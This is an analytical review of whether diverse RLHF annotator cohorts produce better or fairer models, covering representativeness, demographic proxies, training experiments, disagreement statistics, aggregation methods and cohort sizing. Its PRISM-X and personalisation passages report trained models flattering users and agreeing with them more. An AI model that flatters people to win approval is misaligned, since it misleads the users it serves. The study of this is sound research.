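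In *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lodoen and Orchard (2025) write that half of OpenAI's annotators are Filipino or Bangladeshi, citing another paper. The number appears to come from the same survey, where the two nationalities together made up 44% of the answers on nationality. That survey was voluntary and covered one early project, so it doesn't support a claim about OpenAI's whole current workforce. Lodoen and Orchard also describe Anthropic's annotators as largely white, again citing other work.

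Current annotator cohorts may be quite different because vendors now recruit many professionals and people with advanced degrees. That shift probably widens annotators' range of expertise but makes them less representative of users, since they are more educated than the average user. Company disclosures are unlikely to show how representative current cohorts are. The Foundation Model Transparency Index includes a criterion on where data workers live, but that criterion doesn't mention their age or beliefs.

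There is also no single population of users to compare annotators with. People who use a coding assistant differ from those who ask a chatbot about their marriage, so a group of annotators could suit one product and not the other.

PRISM shows how hard it would be to close the gap. It aimed to recruit broadly and ran separate studies for 33 countries, with quotas to keep the countries with the most active workers from dominating. Even so, it could recruit only where Prolific had eligible workers, and census-matched samples were available for just two countries. A commercial project that hires whoever passes a test and is available is unlikely to do better without trying to recruit broadly. Premise 2 is therefore very likely true, though the published figures don't show the current size or direction of the mismatch.

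A mismatch in nationality doesn't necessarily tilt a model towards the annotators' countries. The largest national groups among the InstructGPT respondents were Filipino and Bangladeshi, yet Lodoen and Orchard cite research from Anthropic in which language models' responses were closer to the views of Western audiences. That research isn't specifically about the InstructGPT cohort, so it isn't a direct test. OpenAI's contractors may have reproduced the researchers' preferences, as their selection encouraged, or the pretraining text may have influenced the models more than any annotator did.

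### Demographic categories as proxies for values

Some critics accept that annotators' values matter but doubt that recruiting by age, gender and ethnicity is a sensible way to vary them. *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (2023) supports this doubt. The researchers trained models to predict how individual annotators would label toxic content. Adding components for groups with shared demographic traits didn't significantly improve the predictions. The "ecological fallacy" is the mistake of inferring an individual's behaviour from the average of a group.

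One remedy is to ask people about their values directly, but fewer datasets record values than demographics. All four annotation datasets in *Who and What?* (2026) recorded age and gender, but only one measured moral foundations, a psychological scale of what people regard as right and wrong. People's answers may also be a poor guide to their ratings. In PRISM, what participants said they wanted from a model correlated only weakly with how they later rated the same qualities in real conversations, though Kirk and colleagues suspect that the task's design may partly explain this.

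A better reply is that demographic categories don't have to predict individuals to be useful. If annotators' role is to decide on the public's behalf, a group with no women lacks standing to speak for a public that is half female, however well men might guess women's answers. If their role is to supply evidence about harm, one person who notices the problem may be enough. If the aim is to estimate public opinion, a truly random sample avoids the difficulty because, on average, it matches the public in values and every other trait, including unrecorded ones. The criticism does count heavily against developers who fill demographic quotas from a crowdwork platform and call the result representative, because quotas balance only the traits they name.

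### Questions that opinion can't settle

The other serious objection is that a model shouldn't get its facts from a poll. Annotators' votes don't determine whether a dose of medicine is dangerous or a contract is valid in Ohio. Coyne agrees, and for such questions recommends choosing annotators for their knowledge. If the experts in DICES were right about the 30% of conversations that they called unsafe and the majority called safe, a developer that relied on majority vote would have passed more than 100 unsafe conversations out of 350.

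Kirk and colleagues point out that people may like answers that are bad for them, such as answers from a chatbot that seems too human, or answers that benefit them but harm others. Even a perfectly representative group of annotators would pass these preferences on to the model.

This limits the argument for diversity but doesn't defeat it. Factual questions call for a range of expertise, which is one kind of diversity. For example, a panel of doctors who all trained in one country may not know which medicines patients elsewhere buy without a prescription. Safety questions also involve both facts and values. A toxicologist can establish how much of a substance is lethal, but is no better qualified than other people to decide whether a model should give that information to a worried parent, a novelist or an anonymous teenager.

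Coyne's own example of a political controversy is harder. He asks whether a model should take a stance on who won the 2020 American presidential election or decline to answer. He accepts that there is a fact of the matter, but he would let a representative body decide whether the model answers, because a refusal raises questions of democratic legitimacy. Such a body can plausibly claim the right to decide whether a model discusses elections, but not the right to decide who won. If a majority votes for silence because it dislikes the true answer, it comes close to voting on the fact itself.

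## Whether different annotators produce a different model

Premise 3 is that a model takes on the judgements of its annotator cohort, and premise 4 is that a more diverse cohort would therefore give a better or fairer model. Settling either premise requires training models on different people's judgements and comparing the results, not just surveying annotators.

Premise 3 needs testing even though a reward model learns its scores from the cohort's choices. Much of an assistant's behaviour comes from pretraining, and brief training on comparisons may barely change it. Two groups that disagree about religion may also agree about every pair of answers the developer shows them.

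### Training on one group's ratings

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained separate models on the ratings of women and men, liberals and conservatives, and White and Black participants. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany through Prolific and showed them answers to questions about gender, some of them openly hostile. An uncensored 7-billion-parameter model wrote the 1,761 answers, sometimes with instructions to reply as an empathetic person or as a believer in patriarchy. Each participant rated five answers for toxicity, stereotypical bias, emotional awareness, sensitivity and helpfulness, for a total of 27,375 ratings. Participants earned about $6,000 in total.

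The team then trained seven open models of 1 to 14 billion parameters using direct preference optimisation, updating only a small set of added parameters. The two groups in each contrast supplied equal numbers of ratings. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, scored the toxicity of each trained model's answers from 0 to 1 and judged whether they showed emotional awareness. The last column below gives averages over the seven models, with toxicity scores multiplied by 100.

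| Contrast | Difference in ratings | Difference between trained models |
|---|---|---|
| Men compared with women | 18% lower odds of calling an answer toxic | 3.5 points more toxic |
| Conservatives compared with liberals | 27% higher odds of calling it emotionally aware | 4.9 points less emotionally aware |
| Black compared with White participants | 44% higher odds of calling it emotionally aware | 4.6 points less emotionally aware |

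The middle column shows changes in odds, which are the chance of agreeing divided by the chance of not agreeing, so the differences in probability are smaller than the percentages suggest. If a woman has an even chance of calling an answer toxic, a comparable man, with 18% lower odds, has a 45% chance. Odds 44% higher raise an even chance to 59%. (The paper's abstract gives 27.9% for conservatives on emotional awareness, but that figure is for their ratings of sensitivity.) Men also had 21% lower odds of seeing stereotypical bias, Black participants had 58% higher odds of calling an answer sensitive, and people in their fifties had 41% lower odds than the youngest group of finding one helpful. Whether participants lived in Germany or the United States made no significant difference.

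In all three contrasts, GPT-4o-mini rated the model trained on the more lenient group's ratings worse. A plausible explanation is that people who readily rate an answer as emotionally aware also approve some answers that GPT-4o-mini would rate as cold, and the model learns from those. The effects were limited to the quality that participants had rated. For example, training on women's toxicity ratings made a model no more emotionally aware than training on men's.

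### How far to trust these gaps

Two of the contrasts relied on small groups. The study had 138 Black participants, who rated five answers each, so each model in that contrast was trained on at most 690 ratings of emotional awareness. The 208 conservatives supplied at most 1,040. Each participant also rated a random selection of answers, so the two groups in a contrast rated partly different answers. Two models trained this way would differ somewhat even if the groups judged exactly alike.

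Ali and colleagues did not run a control to show how much two models differ when their annotators come from the same group. They could have split the women at random, trained a model on each half and measured the gap. The agreement across seven models is weaker evidence than it seems, because all seven presumably learned from the same ratings, and any chance pattern in those ratings would show up in all of them.

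People within each group also differed widely. Agreement on toxicity ratings ranged from 0.33 among conservatives to 0.44 among Black participants, as measured by Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A model trained on conservatives' ratings therefore learned an average of judgements from people who often disagreed.

The seven models differed greatly from commercial assistants. All were uncensored or had their refusals removed, which probably left them more room to become less toxic. Two scored 24% and 25% on a four-choice general-knowledge test, about what guessing would get. Light fine-tuning can also change a single model's scores for no obvious reason. The largest model's score on the same test rose by 4.5 points after training on White participants' ratings of emotional awareness, and by 1.9 points after training on Black participants' ratings. An average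 over seven models is steadier, but gaps of three to five points are still modest. Every prompt concerned gender, so the gaps may be smaller for ordinary requests.

Some technical choices had larger effects. Compared with no fine-tuning, training on everybody's toxicity ratings lowered the toxicity score by 0.242, while training on the majority's verdict for each answer lowered it by 0.158. Keeping the disagreement was therefore about 53% more effective, and the difference of 0.084 is more than twice the gap between the men's and women's models. The full set of ratings was also larger, but size can't be the whole explanation, because averaging the ratings left one label per answer, as the majority vote did, and still lowered the score by 0.229. Training only on answers that all raters agreed on lowered it by just 0.039, though only roughly 15% of the answers remained.

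The rating scale mattered about as much as the annotators. Training on five-point ratings reduced toxicity 22% more than training on yes-or-no ratings, a difference of 0.044. The training algorithm mattered more. With toxicity and emotional awareness as joint goals, direct preference optimisation lowered toxicity by 0.159, while a rival reinforcement-learning method lowered it by 0.020. A developer that recruited new annotators and changed its rating form in the same month could easily credit the wrong change for the result.

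### When the answers are all alike

Annotators can only teach a model about differences that appear in the answers they compare. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026), a Meta study first released in 2025, gives the example of a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would like a reply that draws on their faith, and others would prefer a secular one about giving it time. If the model almost always writes secular replies, a devout annotator and an atheist can both only pick the kinder of two secular condolences, and they may well pick the same one.

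The reward model's formula leads to the same conclusion. Suppose, for illustration, that annotators score a reply by its general quality $q$, plus an amount $w$ if it is spiritual. Let $s$ be 1 for a spiritual reply and 0 for a secular one. Then the difference that decides the comparison is

$$r(x,A)-r(x,B) = \big(q(A)-q(B)\big) + w\,\big(s(A)-s(B)\big).$$

If both replies are secular, the last term is zero for any $w$. More annotators, or more varied ones, would not help, because the choice between those two replies does not depend on how much anyone values faith.

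To find out how often this happens, Zhang and colleagues had the polling company YouGov survey 15,000 people, in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday requests, such as for travel tips or help with writing, and chose among four answers to each: two that expressed opposite values, a balanced one and an ordinary one from Meta's Llama 3.3. Most of the opposing values came from two scales that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel use to compare societies. One runs from traditional and religious values to secular and rational ones, and the other from "survival", meaning economic and physical security, to self-expression.

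In every country, people's choices spread widely over both scales. The researchers also had 21 language models answer the same requests, and in English nearly all of their answers fell in the secular, self-expressive corner. The models leaned less heavily that way in French, Italian and Portuguese, and some shifted towards tradition and security in Hindi. The models' scores matched the preferences of only 41% of people, counting everyone whose average was at least as high on both scales as the lowest score any model reached. This count is generous because it includes people more secular than any of the models. However, the main analysis leaves out every case in which someone chose the ordinary Llama answer, so it may understate how content people are with what models already write. A GPT-4o judge placed the models' answers on the scales, and it agreed with the researchers' own labels 80%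 to 91% of the time.

Developers usually generate the answers for a comparison by drawing them independently, from one model or several. Averaged over the 21 models, a set of four answers drawn this way contained at least one traditional answer 15% of the time and at least one survival answer 30%. Making the models pick their words more randomly didn't reliably make the values in their answers more varied.

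As a remedy, Zhang and colleagues propose *negatively correlated sampling*, in which the presence of one kind of answer in a set makes another of the same kind less likely. They ask one model to write all four answers at once and tell it that the answers should "represent diverse values". In the grief example, a model that has just written a secular condolence is then more likely to make the next one spiritual. The share of sets with a traditional answer rose from 15% to 60%, and the share with a survival answer from 30% to 53%.

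Independent draws could reach the same coverage only with more condolences than anyone could sensibly compare. If every request were alike, a 15% chance of at least one traditional answer in four draws would mean a chance of about 4% per draw, since $1-0.96^4$ is about 0.15. Reaching 60% would then take 23 draws.

The team also tested what models learn from the two kinds of answers. Using opening prompts from PRISM, they had GPT-4o stand in for the annotators and always choose the answer closer to a given value, such as tradition. This simulated a cohort that agreed completely, which should be the easiest kind to learn from. When the answers were independent draws, even from PRISM's 21 models, fine-tuned models beat their originals at expressing the chosen value only about half the time. With negatively correlated answers from a single model, they won around 70% to 90% of the time. Because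 GPT-4o both made the choices and scored the results, the experiment shows that negatively correlated answers made the values learnable, but not whether traditional people would have liked the resulting models.

Meta used this sampling to collect *Community Alignment*, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 annotators in the same five countries. About two thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. Annotators earned between $28 and $90 an hour, depending on their country and education.

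### From a divided cohort to one answer

Even when annotators are diverse and give different answers, the model trained on their feedback may not reflect that variety. Coyne points out that a reward model doesn't necessarily represent a diverse pool of annotators, and the penalised objective used to train InstructGPT can produce a one-sided model.

Suppose 70% of a narrow cohort prefers the secular condolence to the spiritual one. The best-fitting gap between the scores for the two replies is $\ln(0.7/0.3)$, about 0.85. With the earlier illustrative penalty of $\beta = 0.1$, the ideal assistant multiplies the odds in favour of the secular reply by $e^{0.85/0.1}$, or nearly 5,000. An assistant that began with no leaning would then give the secular reply more than 99.9% of the time. If a diverse cohort instead splits 55 to 45, the gap falls to 0.20 and the odds rise only about sevenfold. The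 assistant still gives the secular reply 88% of the time, and it would usually give the spiritual one only if a majority of the cohort preferred it.

Real training falls short of this ideal, and the assistant may be able to tell from the user's words which reply to give. But a developer that recruits annotators from a religious minority without changing anything else may see little difference in how the model consoles people.

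### Models trained for particular countries

Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026) at Cornell University tested Meta's dataset in *PLURAL* by training copies of an 8-billion-parameter Llama on its Indian and Brazilian data. They gave the models 900 written dilemmas and had GPT-5 Mini place the answers on nine cultural scales, such as respect for hierarchy and planning for the future. They compared the average scores with those of middle managers in each country, taken from an older survey. Training on the Indian data moved the model's scores moderately closer to those of Indian managers, but training on the larger set of Brazilian data brought them no closer to those of Brazilian managers.

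Agarwal and colleagues built their dataset from an international survey of values instead of hiring annotators. They used language models to turn the answers of 100 people in each of 20 countries into about 500,000 examples, each with a dilemma, a reply that the person would presumably prefer and one they wouldn't. In all five countries tested, training on a country's examples brought the model closer to that country, reducing the error by between 16% (Japan) and 28% (India). A further experiment on India suggests that the survey answers weren't responsible for all of this improvement. With equal amounts of data, examples based on real answers reduced the error by 18%, and examples based on invented personas reduced it by 7%.

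Human evaluators in India and Japan also noticed the difference. When asked which reply was more typical of their country's values, they picked the trained model's over the original's with a probability of 0.72 in India and 0.71 in Japan. The probability in Brazil was 0.58, too close to chance to count as a preference. The difference was easier to detect in this test because the researchers had chosen 36 dilemmas on which the models' automated scores differed most.

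The trained models also remained much more alike than the countries are, so a model can move towards its cohort and still be far from it. The models kept only about 18% of the variation between the national profiles, or 30% when the team used supervised fine-tuning instead of preference training.

In some tests, fine-tuning a model for a culture doesn't move it towards that culture at all. *Population Fidelity* (2026) examined how well models represent groups within a population after "cultural fine-tuning". German fine-tuning improved the match in 42.5% of 1,440 comparisons and worsened it in 49.7%, and Mexican fine-tuning did slightly worse. Each version improved only 18 of 48 comparisons within its own country. This is indirect evidence, because fine-tuning for a culture isn't quite the same as hiring annotators from it, but it is a reason not to assume that training data from a country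 will make a model represent that country's people better.

### A diverse population judges the result

In the country tests, other models did much of the judging. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) instead brought back 530 of the original PRISM participants, from 52 countries, to talk to four models without knowing which was which. The first was an ordinary Llama with 8 billion parameters, and the second was the same model trained further on the pooled ratings of all PRISM participants. The third also learned a separate profile for each participant, and the fourth received a description of the participant in its instructions.

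Participants chose the pooled model's opening reply 28.5% of the time and the ordinary model's 22.0%, compared with 25% by chance. After full conversations, they rated the pooled model 4.3 points higher out of 100. Of the results in these studies, this comes closest to demonstrating premise 4, because the feedback came from a broad group of people and a broad group preferred the resulting model.

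Much of the preference seems to have been for longer replies, though. Opening replies averaged 355 characters from the models trained on PRISM and 306 from the ordinary one, and each extra 100 characters was associated with 1.57 times the odds of being chosen. At that rate, the extra 49 characters alone would raise the odds by about 25%, compared with the pooled model's actual advantage of 31%. The trained models also flattered and agreed with people more, and more often presented themselves as companions. Participants favoured both traits during the experiment, but Kirk and colleagues worry about their long-term effects.

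The experiment did not include a model trained on an equally large but narrow cohort. Feedback from 1,500 young Americans might have produced the same longer, more flattering replies, and the same participants might have liked them just as much. One hint is that the personalised model, which could learn what each participant wanted, scored only 1.5 points above the pooled one. This may be because people mostly want the same things from a chatbot, or because PRISM's answers were too similar to reveal what else they wanted, as the experiments by Zhang and colleagues suggest. These explanations have opposite implications for premise 4, and the data can't show which is right.

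### What "better" meant

Premise 3 is true in a weak form. Using different annotators' judgements in training can change the model if the annotators disagree on the point at issue, but the measured effects are mostly small and sometimes absent. These results come from small models and may not hold for a frontier assistant, whose developer may use far more feedback, some of it from other models.

Premise 4 remains unproven, partly because each study means something different by a better model. For Ali and colleagues, it was one that GPT-4o-mini rated less toxic or more emotionally aware. By that standard, their results count against diversity: if women's ratings produce a less toxic model than men's, a developer that cares only about the score should hire only women, because adding men would presumably make the model worse. They may simply have measured which group's ratings are closer to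 GPT-4o-mini's. They conclude that inclusive methods improve safety, but their best evidence is the benefit of keeping all the ratings, which doesn't show that those ratings must come from a diverse cohort.

For Agarwal and colleagues, a better model was one closer to a country's average values, as judged by GPT-5 Mini and local evaluators. Their dataset includes respondents who think men have more right to a job than women. A model that learned this view would represent those respondents better but might well break its developer's safety rules. In *PRISM-X*, a better model was one that pleased the participants more, even if it did so through flattery.

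A direct test of premise 4 would need two cohorts of equal size, one narrow and one diverse, who judge the same varied answers under the same instructions. The developer would train several models on each cohort's judgements, to see how much models trained on the same judgements differ by chance. People from neither cohort would then judge the models' answers blind. The developer would adjust the results for answer length and report them separately for minorities. A university could easily afford to do this with small models.

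A clear result would matter less if annotators are there to exercise authority, because Coyne's case for representation would then rest on fairness rather than on getting a better model.

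## Disagreement among annotators and the size of cohort it calls for

How many people such cohorts need depends on why annotators disagree. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examines two answers to the question of whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, one 356 words long and the other 53. Suppose three of five annotators choose the short answer and two choose the long one. One of those two may have clicked the wrong button, which is an error. The other may prefer thorough advice, which is a difference of taste (on a weightier subject, it would be a difference of values). One of the three who chose the short answer may have no opinion and have picked it only because the form required a choice.

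The dataset records each of these as a vote. If the developer showed everyone the same pair again next week, the annotator who misclicked would probably change their vote, the one who likes detail probably wouldn't, and the one with no opinion could go either way.

### What more judgements of the same pair buy

Asking several people is a good remedy for error. If one answer really is better and each annotator independently finds it 70% of the time, the majority of three is right with probability

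$$0.7^3 + 3\times 0.7^2\times 0.3 = 0.784.$$

A majority vote of five annotators is right 84% of the time. Compared with using a single annotator, tripling the labour removes a little over a quarter of the mistakes, and using five times as much removes almost half.

Those figures assume that annotators make their mistakes independently. Suppose annotators are right 90% of the time on 60% of the pairs, but the other 40% contain a plausible falsehood that only 40% of annotators notice. Annotators are still right 70% of the time overall, but a majority of five is now right only 72% of the time. On the misleading pairs, the majority is wrong more often than a single annotator, because most annotators make the same mistake. For those pairs, a developer would gain more from one annotator who knows the subject than from five without that knowledge.

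When annotators disagree because their values differ, there is no mistake to correct. If 60% of a population prefers one answer, the majority of a random panel of five will choose it 68% of the time, and the majority of a panel of 101 will do so 98% of the time. The larger panel identifies what most people want more reliably, but if its votes are reduced to a single label, the answer preferred by the other 40% appears less often.

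### What agreement scores measure

Developers often judge the quality of their data by how often annotators agree, but raw agreement can be high by chance. Two people who each mark 90% of passages harmless at random will agree about 82% of the time. A *chance-corrected* score, such as Cohen's kappa, measures how much annotators agree beyond chance, as a fraction of the most they could. If these two agreed on 90% of passages, they would be 8 percentage points above chance out of a possible 18, a kappa of 0.44. Weighted versions give partial credit for near misses, such as "slightly better" against "much better".

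By that weighted measure, Zhang and colleagues report kappas of only 0.27 and 0.39 for two public datasets of comparisons, MultiPref and HelpSteer2. A low score doesn't show whether annotators made mistakes or had different preferences. InstructGPT's annotators agreed with one another about 73% of the time. That rate would arise if each annotator was right about 84% of the time and made errors independently. It would also arise if nobody made mistakes and the population split 84 to 16 on every pair.

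To find the causes, Zhang and colleagues read the answers themselves. They first picked out the pairs on which annotators chose opposite sides and at least one of them felt strongly. These made up 39% of MultiPref, which has four judgements for each of about 10,000 pairs, and 24% of HelpSteer2. In samples of these pairs, the length of the answers helped explain 38% of the disagreements in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2, and a vague request helped explain about a fifth in each. Mistakes in an answer played a part in 14% and 24%. (A disagreement could have several causes.)

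Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025), in *Position: From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, take this to mean that annotation error explains fewer than a quarter of the disagreements. The evidence is weaker than that claim suggests. The category covers mistakes made by the model, not by the annotators, who may miss the model's mistakes or mind them to different degrees. The researchers also inferred the annotators' reasons from the text, so an annotator who chose at random between a long answer and a short one would seem to them to have a preference about length.

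Asking annotators to explain their choices helps separate error from real variation, but Xu and colleagues report that it doesn't fully solve the problem. They also distinguish disagreement from shared indifference. Four annotators who would all call a pair a tie may split two against two on a scale without a tie option, and the dataset then shows a controversy that doesn't exist.

### Answers without a settled opinion

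Survey researchers have long known about this problem. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that many people who answered the same political question twice, months apart, gave almost unrelated answers. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that developers should find out whether annotators hold an opinion before deciding how to combine their opinions.

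Some of their evidence comes from PRISM, in which a few participants happened to score the same reply to the same prompt more than once. One participant scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100. The researchers found 44 such pairs of scores at least 15 points apart. They judged that in 25 of these pairs, the exchange gave nobody a reason to hold a preference. In another 14, they thought the participant had formed a view on the spot, depending on what came to mind. One person scored a noncommittal reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and then at 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second.

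Ghafouri and colleagues selected these cases because the scores conflicted, so the cases can't show how common such conflicts are. In a broader count, 136 of 683 pairs (20%) had conflicting scores. But in more than half of those 136, the replies were not identical, and different replies may deserve different scores.

Their other dataset, PluriHarms, contains 100 people's ratings of how harmful various prompts are, on a scale from 0 to 100. On three pairs of prompts that differed only in wording, 17% of the paired ratings were more than 30 points apart. One annotator rated a request for help disabling a reactor's safety systems 100 and a reworded version 0. Three pairs is a very small sample, and a single researcher decided which prompts were equivalent.

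Ghafouri and colleagues then tested how removing inconsistent annotators changes majority verdicts. They compared how much each person's ratings varied within a theme, such as privacy, with how much random sets of the same person's ratings varied, and kept the half of the annotators who varied less by this measure. They drew panels of five and called a prompt harmful if most of the panel rated it above 50. Removing the inconsistent annotators flipped the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. The consistent half also rated prompts 13 points more harmful on average than the other half.

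The 18.6% may be an upper figure. The paper's appendix lists 17 changed verdicts when only the consistent half voted and 11 when only the inconsistent half did. If 18.6% is the sum of both, dropping the inconsistent annotators changed only about 11% of verdicts. The measure of inconsistency is also debatable, because a careful annotator who rates a mild privacy question 10 and a serious one 90 varies widely within the theme. The researchers also had no independent standard to show that the consistent half was right, and they leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model.

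Even a smaller effect matters for the size of a cohort, because adding more people of the same kind doesn't remove it. Suppose 30% of annotators have no opinion and answer at random, while 80% of the others prefer answer A, which is the right one. Answer A still wins with 71% of all votes, and a larger cohort only makes the estimate of that share more precise. But suppose the annotators without an opinion don't answer at random, and only 30% of them tick "harmful" for a prompt that 55% of the others consider harmful. Then only 47.5% of all votes are for "harmful", so the majority verdict is wrong, and hiring more people of the same kind doesn't correct it.

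A developer has to give annotators the same items twice to detect whether their own answers are inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5% to 8% of each annotator's items, with at least 15 to 20 repeats per person. In their example, this adds $250 to a $5,000 project. Choosing reliable annotators in advance would be cheaper, but age, politics, education and the other traits they tested explained hardly any of the inconsistency.

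### One reward model and a 60/40 split

Now suppose that every annotator has a firm opinion, and that 60% prefer answer A and 40% prefer B. The reward model then scores A higher by $\ln(0.6/0.4)$, or about 0.41. As with the two condolences, training can exaggerate the split. If the assistant was equally likely to give either answer at the start, the ideal result with a drift penalty of $\beta$ is

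$$\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi(B)} = \left(\frac{0.6}{0.4}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

With a weak penalty of 0.1, the odds are $1.5^{10}$, or about 58 to 1, so the assistant gives the majority's answer 98% of the time. If the developer first takes a majority vote among panels of five, the labels favour A by 68 to 32, and the assistant gives A more than 99.9% of the time.

A stronger penalty preserves more of the split. At 0.5 the assistant gives A 69% of the time, and at 1 it gives A 60% of the time. But the same penalty applies to every pair of answers, so a setting that keeps the assistant undecided about religion also makes it less decisive about rudeness. If 90% of annotators prefer a polite reply to a rude one, an assistant trained with a penalty of 1 still gives the rude reply 10% of the time.

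Real reward models may be worse than this calculation suggests, because it assumes that they learn how divided people are. Zhang and colleagues tested whether a small gap between a reward model's scores for two responses indicates that annotators disagreed. On a measure where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect detection, reward models trained in the usual way scored between 0.44 and 0.49, even when the researchers trained them on every individual judgement instead of the majority's. The gaps were about as large on divisive pairs as on pairs that everyone agreed about.

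### Other ways to combine judgements

The simplest alternative is to keep all the labels. Ali and colleagues got less toxic models by training on every rating than by training on the majority vote. Nvidia first published only average scores for HelpSteer2 but later released the individual ones, and Xu and colleagues want other developers to do the same. Zhang and colleagues used individual labels to train reward models that predict a spread of scores for each answer. Their main version predicted which answer people prefer as accurately as an ordinary reward model did. Its score for detecting divisive pairs rose to 0.62 on MultiPref and 0.58 on HelpSteer2, which is still poor. The developer also has to pay for several judgements of each pair, and learns only that people disagree, which doesn't settle what the assistant should say.

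In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) settle disagreement among annotators in favour of the worst-off group. They start with several reward models. They assign each annotator to the model that best predicts that person's choices, refit each model on its own annotators, and repeat until the groups stop changing. Then, at each step of training, they check which group the assistant serves worst and adjust the assistant to raise that group's score.

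Chakraborty and colleagues also tested how a single reward model affects a minority, using annotators simulated by GPT-4. With two groups of equal size, the reward model predicted one group's choices correctly 67% of the time and the other's 70%. When one group outnumbered the other ten to one, accuracy was 72% for the majority and 42% for the minority, which is below the 50% expected by chance. An assistant trained on the ten-to-one data beat the original model in 55% of comparisons by the majority's standard and 45% by the minority's. With MaxMin training, the figures were 57.5% and 60%. The tests used only 50 prompts, and GPT-4 judged the results as well as simulating the annotators, so it isn't clear how well the method would work with real people, who rarely form two neat groups.

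*MaxMin-RLHF* needs more resources because it requires a reward model for every group, and according to *MPO* (2025), balancing competing objectives also makes training unstable. *MaxMin-RLHF* also gives a small group with extreme demands a great deal of influence. It compares scores between groups, but Bradley-Terry scores have no natural zero, so shifting one group's scores could change which group counts as worst off. Somebody therefore has to choose a common scale, and in doing so decides how much each group's dissatisfaction counts.

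A developer can avoid the compromise by training a separate reward model for each group or each user. A devout user then gets the spiritual condolence and an atheist gets the secular one. But each model learns from fewer comparisons, and the developer has to know or guess who the user is. Personalised models can also flatter people or confirm their prejudices. Ghafouri and colleagues add that personalisation depends on a stable preference, which someone who scores the same greeting 10 one time and 100 another doesn't have. Some decisions, such as whether to give out instructions for a nerve agent, can't vary by user.

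Social choice theory, the study of voting rules, offers ways to make one decision for everybody. Suppose 60 people rank three answers A, B, C, and 40 rank them B, C, A. A majority prefers A to each of the others, but 40 people rank it last. The *Borda count* gives an answer two points for each first place and one for each second, so B wins by 140 points to 120, and nobody ranks B last. However, the result depends on which other answers are present. Without C, which nobody ranks first, A beats B by 60 to 40.

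In *Lecture 8* of his course on RLHF, Lambert cites the general result behind such examples. Arrow's theorem of 1950 shows that no rule for combining rankings of three or more options can satisfy a short list of reasonable conditions all at once. The rules also need more than isolated pairs of answers. InstructGPT's rankings of four to nine answers would have suited a Borda count, but many later datasets would not. When a single decision is required, Xu and colleagues suggest following courts, which issue one ruling and publish the dissenting opinions with it.

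### How many people it takes to learn what a group thinks

All of these methods depend on knowing what the groups prefer. Suppose a developer wants to know what share of a group prefers answer A, to within a margin of $e$, with 95% confidence. If it samples the group at random and the group may be evenly divided, it needs

$$n = \frac{1.96^2 \times 0.5 \times 0.5}{e^2}$$

people. For a margin of five percentage points, that is about 385. The size of the group hardly matters unless the group is very small, so 385 Belgians are as informative about Belgium as 385 Indians are about India. Thirty groups take about 11,500 people. Halving the margin to 2.5 points quadruples both numbers.

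A cohort of 11,500 people needn't involve much work. If each person makes 20 comparisons at five minutes each, the total is about 19,200 hours, or fewer than ten people working full time for a year. Meta's survey for its *Community Alignment* project reached 15,000 people in five countries, so a cohort of this size is feasible.

A developer can't save on people by asking a few of them more questions. Twenty annotators who each judge 20 similar pairs supply 400 judgements, but one devout annotator's 20 choices between religious and secular replies mostly repeat the same information. If $m$ is the number of judgements per person and $\rho$ is the correlation between judgements by the same person, the data are worth only

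$$\frac{\text{number of judgements}}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent judgements. With a correlation of 0.2, the 400 are worth 83, and the margin of error grows from 5 points to 11. Thirty regular annotators can therefore produce a huge dataset that says little about what the public thinks.

The formula for 385 also assumes a random sample, which crowdwork platforms don't supply. Xu and colleagues recommend methods from survey research, including quotas for each group, several channels of recruitment and *poststratification*, which gives more weight to people from groups that the cohort lacks. Weighting can make estimates less precise, however. If people over 55 are 25% of users but 5% of a cohort of 1,000, each of them counts five times. The estimate is then about as precise as an unweighted one from 543 people, and 50 annotators represent a quarter of the users.

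### Borrowing information from other groups

If the groups are fairly similar, a developer can manage with fewer people by *partial pooling*. It estimates each group's view as a blend of that group's own answers and the average of all the groups. The weight on the group's own answers is

$$w = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + s^2/n},$$

where $\tau$ is the typical distance between a group's true view and the average, $n$ is the number of people sampled from the group, and $s$ is the spread of individual answers (50 points for an evenly divided question). A large sample or a large difference between groups puts more weight on the group's own data.

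The saving depends heavily on $\tau$. To keep a typical margin of five points for 30 groups, and ignoring the small error in the overall average:

| Typical distance of a group from the average | People per group | People in total |
|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 107 | about 3,200 |
| 5 points | 285 | about 8,500 |
| 10 points | 360 | about 10,800 |
| no pooling | 385 | about 11,500 |

A developer facing gaps of a few points between age groups, like those Taubenfeld and colleagues found, would be near the top of the table. On questions about abortion or religion, the developer would be near the bottom, and pooling would hardly help.

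Those margins are right on average across groups but can be badly wrong for an unusual one. In the first row, a group's own answers get a weight of only 28%, so if a group is actually 20 points from the average, the estimate will place it only about 6 points away. Pooling works worst for minorities with distinctive views, which a diverse cohort is supposed to reveal. A developer can reduce the problem by pooling each group only with similar groups. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on annotator disagreement, likewise separates differences between groups from differences between individuals and argues that models should pool the two in different ways.

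### The "alignment trilemma"

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2025) give a much larger estimate in *Position: The Complexity of Perfect AI Alignment*. They claim that true global representation takes 10 million to 100 million samples, while current practice collects 1,000 to 10,000. They present this as part of a "trilemma", in which no RLHF system can be representative, tractable and robust at the same time.

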